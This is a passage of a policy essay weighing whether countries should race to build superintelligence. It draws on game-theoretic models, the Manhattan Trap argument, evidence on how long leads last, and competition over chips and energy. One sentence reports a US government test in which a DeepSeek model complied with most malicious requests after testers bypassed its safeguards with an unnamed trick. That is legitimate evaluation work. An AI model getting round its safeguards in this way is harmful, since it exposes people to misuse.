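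Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that countries in their game choose only once, though real ones could keep changing course, and that the race again ends with the first superintelligence. The game also has no option to keep going more carefully. Less obviously, one of the countries always wins, even when both pause. Pausing in this game therefore resembles slow, very safe development, so the results may not apply to a ban with no end date.

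*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, has a simpler threshold. If a country's rival holds back, the country should hold back too when:

chance of doom > prize / (prize + harm of doom)

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives an example in which doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 10 per cent. If a ceiling made winning worth a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. One commenter mentions a motive that a ceiling would not weaken. A leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might want it quickly even with no rival to beat.

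### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing often think the prize is far too large for this reasoning to apply. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept their assumptions for the sake of argument. Superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the likely winner, for three reasons:

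1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished.
2. AI that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be just as dangerous to its own developer if it escaped control. A lead that large would also require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the AI.
3. The few people who controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign countries. An American victory could therefore end democracy in America.

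Spying doesn't solve the problem. Rivals can keep up if they can steal the leader's discoveries, but they have more reason to attack if they can't.

The ceiling argument and the Manhattan Trap rest on opposite assumptions but complement each other. If a shared ceiling rules out a decisive advantage, the main reason to race disappears. If it doesn't, the advantage that makes the race attractive also makes it dangerous. Neither argument covers a lead that would be very valuable but wouldn't frighten rivals into starting a war. Katzke and Futerman don't object to seeking that kind of general technological lead, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

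They also deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence. But the threshold is this low only because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

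Another of their examples shows how much a ceiling could matter. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned only with survival would therefore build. But if a shared ceiling would let the United States catch up safely, only a Chinese loss of control would be catastrophic. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the danger from holding back would be 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent, and the government would do better to wait.

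### Is a temporary lead worth the risk?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri argues that a country should not drop safety rules to win the race. Doing so makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow development enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first outweighs the new dangers. Abiri rejects all three premises.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against durable leads. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private AI investment. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024.

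These figures make the convergence look more complete than it was, because scores on a test like MMLU bunch together near the maximum. Followers are still months behind on most broad measures, but no developer has gained a permanent lead. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles, which could still happen.

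Abiri concedes that dropping the rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The dispute is therefore more about what a country could do with a lead than about how long the lead would last. If it could do little, dropping the rules would mean accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

The premise about rules matters just as much. In the numerical example, racing raised a country's chance of arriving first by 30 percentage points. Suppose dropping safety rules raised it by only 5 points but added the same danger. Even if the first to arrive were certain to win the permanent prize, the benefit would be 0.05 × 110, or 5.5, which is less than the expected accident loss of 9, so dropping the rules would be a mistake.

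Abiri's account also weakens a hopeful claim by Roussel and colleagues, who think governments are taking the harm that losing control of AI could cause more seriously. Their evidence of government action comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when the United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes. Abiri describes a later shift in the other direction, in which President Trump treated safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership.

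### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a lead for democracies would make AI safer. In its first scenario, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese developers from training on American models' answers, and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Chinese AI is only a few months behind, American and Chinese companies feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also expects China's government to use near-frontier AI for repression and hacking.

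Anthropic's argument about safety is reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. It also matters who the leader is. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are better evidence about misuse than about the risk of losing control of a very advanced system.

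Trying to widen the lead could also increase enmity. Under the formula, if export controls double both the gap and the enmity, the leader has no more room to be careful than before. Anthropic thinks a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, but China might take the policies that widen the lead as evidence that the United States means to dominate it.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. In a few months, AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and the better AI might be able to disable a rival's forces by hacking alone. If AI improves more slowly, he compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost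 20,000 to 50,000.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large lead in weapons can decide a war, but weaker evidence about a short lead in AI, because the coalition had already built its weapons. Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario, however, needs very little construction, and a distant ceiling wouldn't rule it out. If progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal even though everyone ends up with equally good AI.

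Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be far enough ahead to pause for safety work. If making its AI safe took a six-month pause, a developer with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer with only a two-month lead would never take that risk. Under a low shared ceiling, the leader would lose much less by pausing, because a rival that overtook it would soon reach the ceiling and stop improving. Under a high ceiling, being four months behind could be very dangerous, so his argument holds.

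But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A country that races to build a lead therefore loses some of the safety work the lead was supposed to make possible.

### If software converges, what is left to compete for?

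If every major developer could eventually run AI about as good as anyone else's, better software would no longer give any of them an advantage, but they could still compete for the chips and energy to run it and for opportunities to use it. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, and that countries compete on adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as well as on having the most capable models. It considers the models most important, but warns that China could make up for slightly worse AI by using it sooner and more widely.

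A simple calculation supports this warning. Suppose the leader's AI raises output by 50 per cent wherever people use it, and the follower's raises it by 45 per cent. If the leader uses its AI in 30 per cent of its economy, its total output rises by 15 per cent. If the follower uses its own in 60 per cent, its output rises by 27 per cent. Near a ceiling, differences in adoption could easily outweigh the remaining differences in quality.

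Chips may be harder to equalise. Anthropic cites one estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. With equally good software, it could then run 11 times as many copies of the same AI. In the Blotto game, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, a side with an eleventh of its opponent's troops can expect to win less than 5 per cent of the battlefields, provided there are at least 22. Real contests may be less lopsided, especially if both sides have more computing power than they can put to good use.

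A lead in chips would also stop compounding through better software. Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a developer run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and therefore to better AI. At a software ceiling, there would be no better algorithms to find, though extra chips would still let a country run more copies of its AI.

The country with the best AI today might not win a contest over energy. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that a single one would eventually need about 100 gigawatts. He noted that China had built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If equal software made chips and electricity the deciding factors, China's construction of power plants would become more important relative to the American lead in AI research.

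Competition over resources could be safer than competition over software in one respect, because a country can build power stations without skipping safety tests on its AI. Competition over resources would also be slower and easier for rivals to see. But the pressure to deploy AI quickly would remain, including in armies and government offices, where mistakes can do serious harm.

Resources could also bring back the permanent prize. If the first country to reach the ceiling could secure enough factories, energy and suppliers before the others arrived, q would be high again in the numerical example, and racing could be worthwhile even though every country ended up with equally good AI.
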